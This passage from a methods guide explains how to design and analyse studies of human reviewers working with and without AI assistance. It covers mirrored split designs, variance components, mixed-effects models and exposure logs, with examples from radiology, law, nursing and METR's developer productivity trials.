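2. They put the reviewers in pairs, matching them by experience where possible.
3. For one reviewer in each pair, they pick half the cases in every group at random. That reviewer judges these cases with AI and the rest alone.
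4. The other reviewer in the pair gets the mirror image, with AI wherever the partner works alone.
5. They draw new random halves for each pair. They also mix the aided and unaided cases in random order, or put them in two blocks and vary which block comes first.

With four reviewers and four X-rays, the plan might look like this:

| | Nodule, X-ray 1 | Nodule, X-ray 2 | Healthy, X-ray 3 | Healthy, X-ray 4 |
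|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | AI | Alone | AI | Alone |
| Reviewer 2 | Alone | AI | Alone | AI |
| Reviewer 3 | AI | Alone | Alone | AI |
| Reviewer 4 | Alone | AI | AI | Alone |

Four different reviewers judge each X-ray, two with AI and two without. Each reviewer sees one X-ray with a nodule and one from a healthy patient in each condition, so prevalence is the same with and without AI and cannot distort the comparison of precision.

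Researchers can estimate each case's difficulty by counting how many pilot reviewers miss it. Those reviewers cannot take part in the study because they have already seen the cases. A rough estimate is enough, because mirroring balances any differences in difficulty that remain after sorting. For example, a nodule that is unexpectedly hard to see will lower recall in both conditions.

In a weaker version of this design, every reviewer judges set A alone and set B with AI. This version is easier to run and looks much the same in a methods section. But if set B happens to contain easier nodules, recall will be higher with AI even if the AI has no effect. Agreement among reviewers doesn't rule this out, since all of them had the easier set when they used the AI.

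### Standard errors of four designs

A study's estimate would come out differently with other reviewers or other cases. The standard error measures by how much. To compare designs, suppose that a study measures recall and that six components make the judgments vary. The values are invented:

| Component | What it describes | Variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | Some reviewers find more than others | 0.0025 | 5 |
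| *C0* | Some cases are easier than others | 0.04 | 20 |
| *TR* | A reviewer's recall shifts with the condition | 0.0004 | 2 |
| *TC* | Recall for a case shifts with the condition | 0.0025 | 5 |
| *RC* | A reviewer is unusually good or bad at a particular case | 0.01 | 10 |
| *E* | Everything else, including luck | 0.12 | 35 |

They add up to about 0.175, which is the variance of a yes-or-no result when average recall is about 77%. *TR* and *TC* take independent values in each condition, so the AI can help some reviewers and some cases more than others.

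The estimated effect of the AI is the average aided recall minus the average unaided recall. With *N* reviewers and *C* cases, its variance depends on the design. The last column gives the standard error for ten reviewers and 100 cases:

| Design | Variance of the estimated effect | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed: everyone judges every case in both conditions | 2*TR*/*N* + 2*TC*/*C* + 2*E*/(*NC*) | 1.9 |
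| Mirrored split | 2*TR*/*N* + 2*TC*/*C* + 4(*RC* + *E*)/(*NC*) | 2.5 |
| Separate groups: half the reviewers work alone, half with AI | 4(*R* + *TR*)/*N* + 2*TC*/*C* + 4(*RC* + *E*)/(*NC*) | 4.2 |
| Fixed halves: everyone does set A alone and set B with AI | 2*TR*/*N* + 4(*C0* + *TC*)/*C* + 4(*RC* + *E*)/(*NC*) | 4.8 |

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give equivalent formulas for these and 11 other designs. They call the mirrored split the counterbalanced design, although nobody in it judges a case twice.

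In the mirrored split, *R* and *C0* cancel because every reviewer and every case appears equally often in both conditions, but *RC* remains. Suppose a radiologist spots a nodule on an X-ray only because a patient last year had one just like it. In a crossed design, that luck helps in both conditions, but in a split it helps only in the condition where the radiologist saw the X-ray.

In the mirrored split, ten reviewers and 100 cases give 500 judgments in each condition. *RC* + *E* therefore adds 0.13/500 to the variance of each average and twice that, 0.00052, to the variance of the difference. The reviewers' shifts add 0.00008 and the cases' shifts add 0.00005, for a total of 0.00065. The square root of this total is the standard error, about 0.025 or 2.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval would extend about 5 points either side of the estimate.

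Separate groups do worse because one group of five reviewers may be better than the other. Fixed halves do worst in this example, and hiring more reviewers hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers, the standard error would be 4.1 points, because two sets of 50 cases differ in difficulty by chance. Judd and colleagues show that statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect, has a similar limit. When each case appears in only one condition, the sample of cases limits the maximum power, however many participants there are.

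The crossed design has the smallest standard error partly because reviewers make 2,000 judgments in it, compared with 1,000 in each of the others. If the same ten reviewers made 2,000 judgments in a mirrored split, they would cover 200 cases, and the standard error would return to 1.9 points. Avoiding repeats therefore need not take more of the reviewers' time, but it requires another 100 cases with a reliable reference standard. These may be easy to find in an archive of biopsied patients and very hard to find for a rare disease.

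Mirroring reduces the number of cases a study needs. If each of the ten reviewers had 100 cases of their own, half aided and half not, the study would need 1,000 cases instead of 100 shared ones. Its standard error would also be slightly larger, at 2.8 points rather than 2.5, because differences in case difficulty would no longer cancel.

*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* gave each of 16 readers a different set of 30 prostate MRI scans, 480 in total. In the first session, each reader judged 15 scans with AI and 15 without, and four weeks later they swapped the conditions. The first session alone is a split without mirroring, because each scan was judged once, either with AI or without. The second session added the missing condition, but the reader had already seen the scan. If readers had traded scans with a partner instead, each scan would still have had one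 judgment with AI and one without, and the four-week wait would have been unnecessary.

### How much carryover makes the split the better choice

The crossed design has a smaller standard error than a split with the same cases, but carryover can bias its result. Mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, accounts for both problems. With ten reviewers and 100 cases, it is 0.00037 + bias² for the crossed design and 0.00065 for the mirrored split. The mirrored split has the lower error when the bias exceeds the square root of 0.00028, or about 1.7 points.

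In the earlier carryover example, the counterbalanced study was off by 1 point and the fixed-order study, in which everyone started unaided, was off by 3 points. The counterbalanced study would still be more accurate than the 100-case split, but the fixed-order study would not. A mirrored split with 200 cases would be more accurate than both studies, because it has practically the same standard error as the crossed design and no bias from remembered cases.

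More generally, the split has the smaller mean squared error when

bias² > (4*RC* + 2*E*)/(*NC*).

Carryover matters more in large studies because adding reviewers and cases reduces chance variation but not bias. With 20 reviewers and 200 cases, a carryover bias of just over 0.8 points is enough to make splitting the case set the better choice.

Most imaging studies are smaller than that. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, reports a median of six readers per study. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 25 to 100 diseased cases and about as many without disease. With six reviewers and 50 positive cases, the standard error would be 3.2 points for a crossed design and 4.4 for a mirrored split, so the split would be better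 only if carryover bias exceeded 3.1 points. A small crossed study with a good washout can therefore be the better choice for routine X-rays. For a software bug that takes an hour to find, however, carryover is likely to be far larger than 3 points.

All these figures are for recall, so *C* counts only the positive cases. To judge 100 positive cases, a reviewer must judge 200 cases in total if half the set is positive, or 10,000 at a natural prevalence of 1%. For specificity, *C* counts only the negative cases, which are usually easier to collect.

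A split gives an average effect but little information about any one reviewer. In the example, each person judges 50 positive cases alone and 50 others with AI, and the difference between those two scores has a standard error of about 8 points. Someone who scores 10 points lower with AI may just have had harder cases in that half. A split also cannot show which answers the AI changed, because no reviewer gives two answers to the same case.

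### Lessons that carry over to other cases

Even when nobody sees a case twice, reviewers can apply what they learn from the AI to later unaided cases. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a randomised trial with about 100 law students in which using AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. Daniel Schwarcz, who co-authored the study, said that AI had helped the students understand the governing legal framework. In a split design, a student helped in this way might do better on a later unaided task about the same area of law, and the comparison would then understate the AI's benefit.

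Reviewers may apply lessons learned from the AI to later unaided cases, even when aided and unaided cases are mixed at random. Separating the two kinds of cases into blocks offers more protection, because half the reviewers then finish all their unaided cases before they see any AI output. Researchers can compare those judgments with the unaided judgments of reviewers who worked with AI first. A difference could also come from practice, so it helps to have a few reviewers work alone in both blocks.

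Choosing tasks from unrelated areas also reduces this kind of carryover. This is easier with chest X-rays and contracts than with bugs in a single program, where understanding one part helps a reviewer find the next bug.

### A mixed-effects analysis

A mixed-effects model allows for the fact that the same reviewers and cases keep recurring in the data. It splits each judgment into parts:

judgment = overall average + effect of AI + reviewer's level + reviewer's own response to AI + case's difficulty + case's own response to AI + remainder

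The researchers want to know the overall average and the effect of AI, which are fixed effects. The four parts for individual reviewers and cases are random effects. The model treats the reviewers and cases as samples from larger populations, so the confidence interval shows how much the result might change with other reviewers and cases.

The data file needs one row per judgment, with columns for the reviewer, the case, the condition and the result. In the statistical language R, the model for a numerical score is

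`lmer(score ~ condition + (condition | reviewer) + (condition | case))`

If the condition column contains +0.5 for aided judgments and −0.5 for unaided ones, its coefficient is the estimated effect of AI. Judd and colleagues warn against using 1 and 0 without thought, because that coding changes what the variances mean. The model has no separate term for a reviewer doing unusually well or badly on a particular case (*RC*). Each reviewer sees each case only once, so the remainder includes both *RC* and *E*.

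A common shortcut is to calculate each reviewer's average with and without AI and run a paired t-test on the differences. With fixed halves, this can badly underestimate the standard error. If set B is easier, all ten reviewers improve together, and their agreement makes the AI's effect look more certain than it is. In the example, the t-test would give a standard error of about 2.4 points when the true one is 4.8. Judd and colleagues also found published analyses that treated shared cases as though every participant had different ones, which makes false positives more likely for the same reason.

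For yes-or-no decisions, researchers use a logistic version of the model. They fit it to the positive cases to estimate recall and to the negative cases to estimate specificity, then convert the results from log-odds into percentages. They can calculate precision from recall and specificity at a stated prevalence. For decision time, they model the logarithm of the seconds spent on each case, and the exponential of the AI coefficient is the ratio of time with AI to time without it. The term for the case is especially useful here because a 40-page contract takes longer to read than a two-page one, whoever the reviewer is.

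*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* combines the methods. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which include the logistic version, for recall, specificity and precision, and the Obuchowski-Rockette method for the area under the ROC curve, which cannot be calculated from a single judgment.

A study with very few reviewers provides little information about how much people differ in their response to AI. The software may estimate that variation as zero, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four reviewers, and preferably more, for conclusions about reviewers in general. With fewer, they suggest limiting the conclusions to the reviewers who took part.

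### Split-plot reader studies

Imaging researchers have long divided cases among readers, but mostly to reduce the workload. In a paired split-plot design, each group of readers has its own group of cases and reads all of them under both conditions. Each reader still sees every assigned case twice, so the study needs a washout period, just as a fully crossed one does.

The statistics are still useful for planning a split. Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018), in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies*, proved that dividing readers and cases into groups can reduce the standard error for the same number of readers and readings, but this requires more cases with a verified diagnosis. The standard error can fall because five pairs of readers with 100 different cases each draw on 500 patients, while ten readers who read the same 100 cases all depend on the same sample. *Reducing the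 Number of Reader Interpretations in MRMC Studies* evaluated a similar design and reported that it substantially reduces the number of readings needed in large studies.

The same idea works in a mirrored split. If the ten reviewers formed five pairs and each pair had its own 100 cases, the standard error would fall only from 2.55 to 2.47 points. The gain is small because *TC* is small in the example, and it would be larger for an AI that helps a lot on some cases and misleads reviewers on others.

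Hillis and Schartz describe five designs for which their free program calculates sample sizes. In two of them, no reader needs to see a case twice. One uses a separate group of readers for each condition, and the other assigns each case to only one condition, as fixed halves do. Hillis and Schartz point out that researchers use these two designs out of necessity rather than to save effort, for example when a patient can undergo only one of two invasive tests. Studies of AI assistance are less restricted because two reviewers can judge the same case, one with assistance and one without, which makes mirroring possible.

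Their example shows that separate groups require more readers and more readings. It uses estimates of variation from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on MRI scans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve, a crossed study would need eight readers and 134 cases, or 2,144 readings. With separate groups, it would need 20 readers and 135 cases, or 2,700 readings. A crossed study with only three readers would not reach that 80% chance even with 2,000 cases.

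The mirrored split is not one of the five designs, so researchers who want to compare ROC areas need a method that fits it. *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs* (Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis, 2012) compared three methods of analysing split-plot studies on simulated data. All three produced false positives at close to the intended rate and had nearly identical power. *A Marginal-Mean ANOVA Approach for Analyzing Multireader Multicase Radiological Imaging Data* (Hillis) extended one of them to any balanced design, meaning one with equal numbers throughout, which includes a complete mirrored split. If a reviewer drops out halfway, the design is no longer balanced, and a mixed-effects model of the individual judgments is usually easier to apply.

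### Code reviewers with an AI critic

Splits are most attractive for long tasks, because people remember the solutions. In an early example, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Models have since improved so much that the paper's numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the design problems have not changed.

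Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote reviews of the code, spending about 50 minutes on each. In the aided condition, they started from a review that already contained the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Other contractors then rated several reviews of the same program side by side, without knowing where each came from.

On programs with errors that a person had caught before, raters preferred aided reviews to unaided ones 60.4% of the time. McAleese and colleagues give an interval of 58.0% to 62.8%, but at a confidence level of only 69%; a standard 95% interval would run from about 56% to 65%. Aided reviews covered the serious problems more completely, but also contained more trivial complaints and imaginary bugs. Raters preferred the AI critic's own reviews to unaided ones about as often (62.8%), though these contained more imaginary bugs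 than the aided reviews.

McAleese and colleagues do not report how they assigned programs to aided and unaided contractors. Because raters compared reviews of the same program, differences in difficulty cancel out. Differences between the contractors cancel only if the same people worked in both conditions about equally often. Otherwise, some of the gain could come from better reviewers using the critic more often.

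The choice of programs also affects the comparison. This set favours unaided reviewers because a person had already caught every error in it. In another set, contractors inserted bugs and were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. That set is therefore harder than usual for the AI, and bugs that people invent may differ from those that models produce.

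Another of their comparisons is an unfair test of the second-look effect, because the two groups of answers were selected differently. The critic examined ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, a person checked the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated answers that had been called flawless, without a critique, the figure was 6%, but these answers had not been picked out by the critic as suspicious. A fair test would take the suspicious answers and randomly assign each one to be checked by a new reviewer with or without the critique.

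McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment with a firmer reference standard. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed the tests. The critic did not significantly improve their accuracy. People may prefer an aided review without being better at telling correct code from incorrect code, so a study should measure recall and precision directly where it can.

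### Law students with six assignments

Legal researchers have described their assignments more fully. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4, timed them, and graded the work without knowing who had used AI. The study had 60 students with four tasks each, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, but made the students much faster.

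*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a later trial led by Schwarcz and Sam Manning, tested two newer tools: OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers. The trial split tasks across three conditions instead of two. Each of 127 students did two tasks alone, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, without repeating any (Michigan Law, 2025). The researchers randomised the conditions across tasks and students.

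LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that both tools substantially improved quality in four of the six tasks and saved time in nearly all of them. Memory cannot explain these gains, and differences in ability between the students are unlikely to, since each student contributed equally to all three conditions.

The trial's weak point is that it used only six tasks (*C* = 6). Each task had about 42 students per condition, which is plenty to show whether a tool helped with that task. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), describes the six as typical work for a junior associate. Another six typical tasks might have given a different average, particularly as the tools clearly improved some tasks and not others. This uncertainty would shrink with six more tasks but not with another hundred students.

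### Nurses with ten patients

Having few cases is an even bigger problem when the AI is right about some and wrong about others. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied how nurses respond to an AI that predicts emergencies. Their experiment, which they also describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), involved 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked alone, with the AI's risk estimate, with its notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

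Nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages give the change in nurses' concern as a share of the gap in concern they showed between emergencies and other patients when they worked alone. Doing about 100% worse therefore means that the AI moved their concern in the wrong direction by as much as that whole gap.

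The AI Frontiers article does not specify which nurse saw which patient in which configuration. If every nurse saw each of the ten patients once, no nurse can have seen equal numbers in all four configurations, because ten is not divisible by four. The study would have had to balance the configurations by rotating them across nurses. That is easy with more than 450 participants, but readers need to know that it happened.

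The nurses' results also show why an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose an AI raises recall by 10 points on 90% of cases but misleads nurses on the other 10%, lowering recall by 40 points. The average gain is 5 points. But the effect varies so much between cases that a study with ten randomly chosen cases would have a standard error of at least 4.7 points, even with unlimited nurses. By chance, it might include no misleading cases, or three. With 100 cases, the part of the standard error due to variation between cases would fall to 1.5 points.

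Researchers who want to know what happens when the AI is wrong should include enough of those cases to analyse separately, and also report a figure for the mix of right and wrong advice expected in practice. They should sort the cases by whether the AI is right before assigning them, so that no reviewer gets all the misleading advice.

### Keeping an exposure log

A split works only if the reviewers are new to the cases. This is easy to ensure in a single study, but harder when a hospital or company uses the same reviewers and cases to test every new version of its AI.

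An exposure log records every contact between a person and a case. Each entry should give the reviewer, the case, the date, the condition, the AI version and the output it displayed. It should also record whether the reviewer later learned the correct answer. The software that assigns cases can check the log and withhold any case the reviewer already knows.

People can become familiar with a case without judging it. At OpenAI, contractors from the same pool inserted bugs, wrote reviews and rated other people's reviews. Someone who has inserted a bug into a program can't give a fresh judgment of it, and someone who has rated four reviews of the program may know the bug just as well. McAleese and colleagues did not let contractors rate their own reviews in the evaluation, because people tended to overrate their own work. A log would also need to record the other kinds of contact with a case,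 including practice sessions, work on the reference standard and discussions with colleagues.

The log should link cases that are nearly the same. Fink and colleagues found that radiologists can recognise a patient from a follow-up X-ray, so two scans of one patient should count as one case. So should two drafts of a contract or two bugs with the same cause.

It is best to show each reviewer a case only once. A bank of 400 positive cases therefore lasts a fixed panel of reviewers for four studies if each person judges 100 of them per study. New reviewers can reuse the whole bank, unless the answers have spread.

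It is better to retire cases in batches for the whole panel than one reviewer at a time. If each of ten reviewers has seen a different random half of the 400 cases, any two of them would still share about 100 unseen cases, enough for a mirrored pair, but all ten would share fewer than one on average. If everyone works through the same batch in the same study, no reviewer will have seen the remaining batches.

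A case is spoiled for everybody if the organisers discuss its answer with the panel, if it appears in a publication, or if the developers use it to train or adjust the AI. Sending a case to an outside AI service can have the same effect if the provider trains on what it receives. Organisers should therefore keep a few batches away from people and models until they need them.

When the next version of the AI arrives, researchers could save cases by keeping the old unaided judgments and collecting only new aided ones. However, the old reviewers know the cases, so other people would have to make the new judgments. The study would then compare separate groups, with a standard error of 4.2 points in the example instead of 2.5, and any change in training or working habits since the old judgments would look like an effect of the AI.

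## Randomising tasks that can be done only once

A mirrored split needs two people who can do the same task, but once a programmer has fixed a bug in a live project, nobody else can fix it. Researchers can still randomly choose, for each task, whether the programmer may use AI. They then compare the average time taken on the two groups of tasks.

As in a split, differences between people largely cancel out, but differences between tasks remain because each task is done in only one condition. One bug may take ten minutes and the next five hours, so the study needs either a great many tasks or a good way to adjust for each task's difficulty.

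### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The best-known trial of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial worked like this:

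1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and where possible split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
4. Developers did the tasks in any order they liked, usually recorded their screens, and submitted the code to the project for its normal review.
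5. They reported how much time they had spent before and after the review.

They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and versions of Claude that were among the best models in early 2025 but are now long out of date.

Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before randomising them because AI can change what people count as a task. Some earlier trials counted lines of code or proposed code changes. Those counts can rise without more work getting done, such as when the AI writes wordier code or a developer splits one change into three. A fixed list mostly prevents this, though developers can still do a more elaborate job on the same task. With AI allowed, they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

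Developers could ignore the AI when they thought it wouldn't help. In the screen recordings the researchers checked, developers used no AI in 16% of the AI-allowed tasks and used it against the rules in three of 54 AI-disallowed tasks. The analysis still has to group tasks by random assignment, because grouping them by actual use would fill the AI group with tasks that developers thought suited AI. The trial therefore estimates the effect of permission to use AI, which is also what an employer controls.

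### How a forecast removes noise

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

log(time) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(forecast without AI) + remainder

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β* compares AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks that had the same forecast, and exp(*β*) is the time ratio. If *β* is 0.174, for example, the ratio is 1.19, so tasks take 19% longer with AI allowed.

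Suppose two five-hour tasks are assigned by chance to the AI-allowed group. In a raw comparison, the extra hours would count against the AI. The regression adjusts for the developer's forecast that these tasks would be long by comparing their actual times with those usual for tasks with similar forecasts. For AI-disallowed tasks, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59. If the logarithms of the two times were about as closely correlated, the forecasts explained roughly a third of the variation, and adjusting for them improves precision as much as having 50% more tasks.

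The forecast doesn't bias the estimate because developers made it before the coin flip, so the flip cannot have influenced it. The forecast doesn't need to be accurate. A developer who always expects to finish in half the real time is equally wrong about both groups of tasks, and a worthless forecast would only fail to reduce the noise. A difficulty rating made after the work, however, could bias the estimate. If AI turned a hard bug into an easy one, the developer might rate the bug as easy. The regression would then compare it with bugs that were easy all along and hide the AI's benefit.

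The adjustment mattered a good deal in this trial. Before adjustment, tasks took 34% longer on average with AI allowed. But by chance, the tasks in that group were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other group. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, which is close to the regression's 1.19. The use of logarithms may explain the remaining difference.

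The regression assumes that times are equally unpredictable in both conditions. If AI sped up most tasks but occasionally added hours to one, exp(*β*) would understate the average time with AI.

### Slower, but convinced they were faster

In the final estimate, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Resampling the developers as well as the tasks gives a somewhat wider interval, as expected with only 16 developers.

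Before the work, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The slowdown held up under most of the obvious checks. On tasks with usable recordings, it was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. Developers failed to finish seven AI-disallowed tasks and six AI-allowed ones that they had committed to, but those who finished everything still had a slowdown of 21%. The order of the work could have biased the result, because developers chose it after the coin flips and might have saved the unaided tasks for when they felt fresh. Nobody reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

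The result applies to experts working in code they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025. The gap between belief and measurement is of more lasting interest, because people still use self-reports to judge AI tools. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. AI tools had improved a great deal since that trial, so much of the reported gain may be real, but a survey alone can't show how much.

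Developers in the trial were better at judging which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks for which they had forecast the largest time savings. This ability caused a problem in METR's next study.

### When people will not work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools and the same basic design. METR (2026) reported the results in February for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

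| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the results alone are compatible with AI making no difference. METR nevertheless thought that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, and that the study had lost many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI.

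More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also deterred some, but METR thinks the main reason was that developers expected more from AI.

Developers who took part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had withheld some because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

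Here is an invented example of what withholding does. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 120 minutes without AI:

| | Number of tasks | Minutes each, alone | Minutes each, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 6 | 120 | 108 |
| Tasks that suit AI | 4 | 120 | 30 |

Doing all ten tasks would take the developer 1,200 minutes alone and 768 with AI, a saving of 36%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that suit AI, the saving on the remaining eight is 26%. If the developer withholds all four, it is 10%. In each case, assigning the submitted tasks by coin flip gives an unbiased estimate of the saving on those tasks, but they don't represent the developer's normal work. Recruiting more developers who also withhold all four would only narrow the interval around 10%.

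This bias depends on developers recognising which tasks suit AI. There is some evidence that they can, from the first trial and from TFD's (2026) reanalysis of the second study's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. In the reanalysis, AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks where developers had forecast a gain of at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger contrast, and did not calculate the figures' uncertainty, so this is only modest support.

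TFD also made a rough correction for the missing data. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains in the data, which raised the estimated overall saving from 6% to 20%. But the correction can't account for gains larger than those in the data, and developers held back just the kind of task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two.

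Unfinished tasks cause a different problem, because they upset the balance created by the coin flip. In the second study, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks take 60 minutes without AI and half take 180, and that AI saves 25% on both. The average is then 120 minutes without AI and 90 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks assigned without AI, the average for the finished tasks in that group falls to 100 minutes, and the apparent saving falls to 10%.

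Developers forecast how long each submitted task would take, so researchers can check whether the abandoned tasks were expected to take longer. The regression adjusts for any such difference, but it cannot adjust for anything the developer discovered only after starting, such as a bug that was much harder to fix than it looked.

### Timing someone who runs several agents

In the second study, developers increasingly used AI agents that work on their own for a while, and they often did something unrelated while they waited. Some told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

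Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent on task A, works by hand on task B for 40 minutes, then spends ten minutes checking the agent's work. Task A took 60 minutes from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's time. If it would have taken 50 minutes by hand, AI either added ten minutes or saved 30, depending on which figure the developer reports. If a study lets each participant choose which figure to report, its data will mix the two measures.

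Active time is the better measure of labour, but someone has to record it. METR (2026) tried to measure it from 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, a coding agent. The method divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts only once even if the person typed to three agents, so the same ten minutes are not counted three times. However, the method records no active time for someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing, which would be a serious flaw when measuring people whose job is to review AI output.

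By this measure, staff completed their tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as an AI model estimated they would have without AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The person with the largest gain averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. This suggests that a trial in which people do one task at a time may understate how much AI can help them, though it doesn't prove that running more agents saves more time.

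METR suggests letting participants work on several tasks at once or giving them larger tasks that they can divide among agents. Researchers could also randomise whole batches, such as a day's tasks, and measure the total active time for each batch. Developers could then run as many agents as they liked, and nobody would have to work out how much time each task took. The results would be less precise, because 50 tasks in batches of five provide only ten random assignments.

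### Fixed tasks, assigned developers and shorter trials

In its February report, METR listed several other designs. The simplest is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can withhold tasks that suit AI. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers all built the same small web server, with or without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Becker and colleagues report that the Copilot users were 56% faster, but object that the task was unlike most programming and probably similar to much of the AI's training data. Assigned tasks also can't show whether developers get more done in their actual work, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out.

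Fixed tasks can reveal misplaced confidence just as well as real ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. It compared people's predictions with the times of about 1,000 others who did fixed tasks alone or with AI under a hidden timer. Participants in the AI condition had to send the AI at least one message, so the study measured the effect of using AI rather than of being free to use it. The study also disabled copying and pasting for those who worked alone, which may have slowed them for reasons unrelated to AI.

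METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active time to speed up a program for training an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

Nobody had to give up AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. A budget of active time also suits people who run several agents. But the result shows only how much better one model is than another. To find the gain over no AI, researchers would have to multiply 1.8 by the gain from Opus 4.6, and measuring that gain would again require people who work without AI. The pilot also used a single task, and the ratio might be quite different on another.

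Another option is to assign each developer to work always with AI or always without it. Developers then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects even more of them to refuse to take part. The estimate is also less precise, as in any comparison between separate groups.

Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept random assignment and finish their tasks. These trials would be expensive, and more so as AI improves. At $150 an hour, the same task costs $300 if it takes two hours with AI and $3,000 if it takes 20 hours without it. A short trial would probably have to exclude such tasks, and would then miss the large gains that the second study missed.

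A simpler change would be to give each task an 80% chance of being assigned to AI, instead of 50%. Developers objected to doing half their work without AI, but might accept a fifth. The uneven split would require about 56% more tasks for the same precision, which would be worthwhile if it kept the keenest AI users in the study. Researchers could also draw tasks at random from a project's existing list instead of asking developers to submit them. Developers could still refuse a task, but the researchers would know which ones they had refused and could ask for forecasts on those too.

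Even if participants cooperate fully, the measured speedup depends on which tasks the study includes, because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a programmer used to spend all day fixing bugs and now also builds charts that weren't worth building before. AI makes the bug fixes 1.2 times as fast and the charts five times as fast. METR (2026) shows that the gain in the value of the programmer's work lies between the speedup on the old mix of tasks and the speedup on the new mix. If developers list their tasks expecting to use AI on half of them, the list probably falls between the two mixes, so a perfectly run trial would not measure either speedup exactly.

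## Randomising people or live cases

The developers in METR's study chose which tasks to submit, so they could hold back tasks that suited AI. Judges and radiologists cannot do this, because bail hearings and screening mammograms arrive whether or not anyone wants to do them without AI. Researchers can therefore randomise, as each case arrives, whether the reviewer sees the AI's output. They can also randomly assign people to work with or without AI for the whole study, and neither design requires anyone to judge a case twice.

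### Assigning people to one condition

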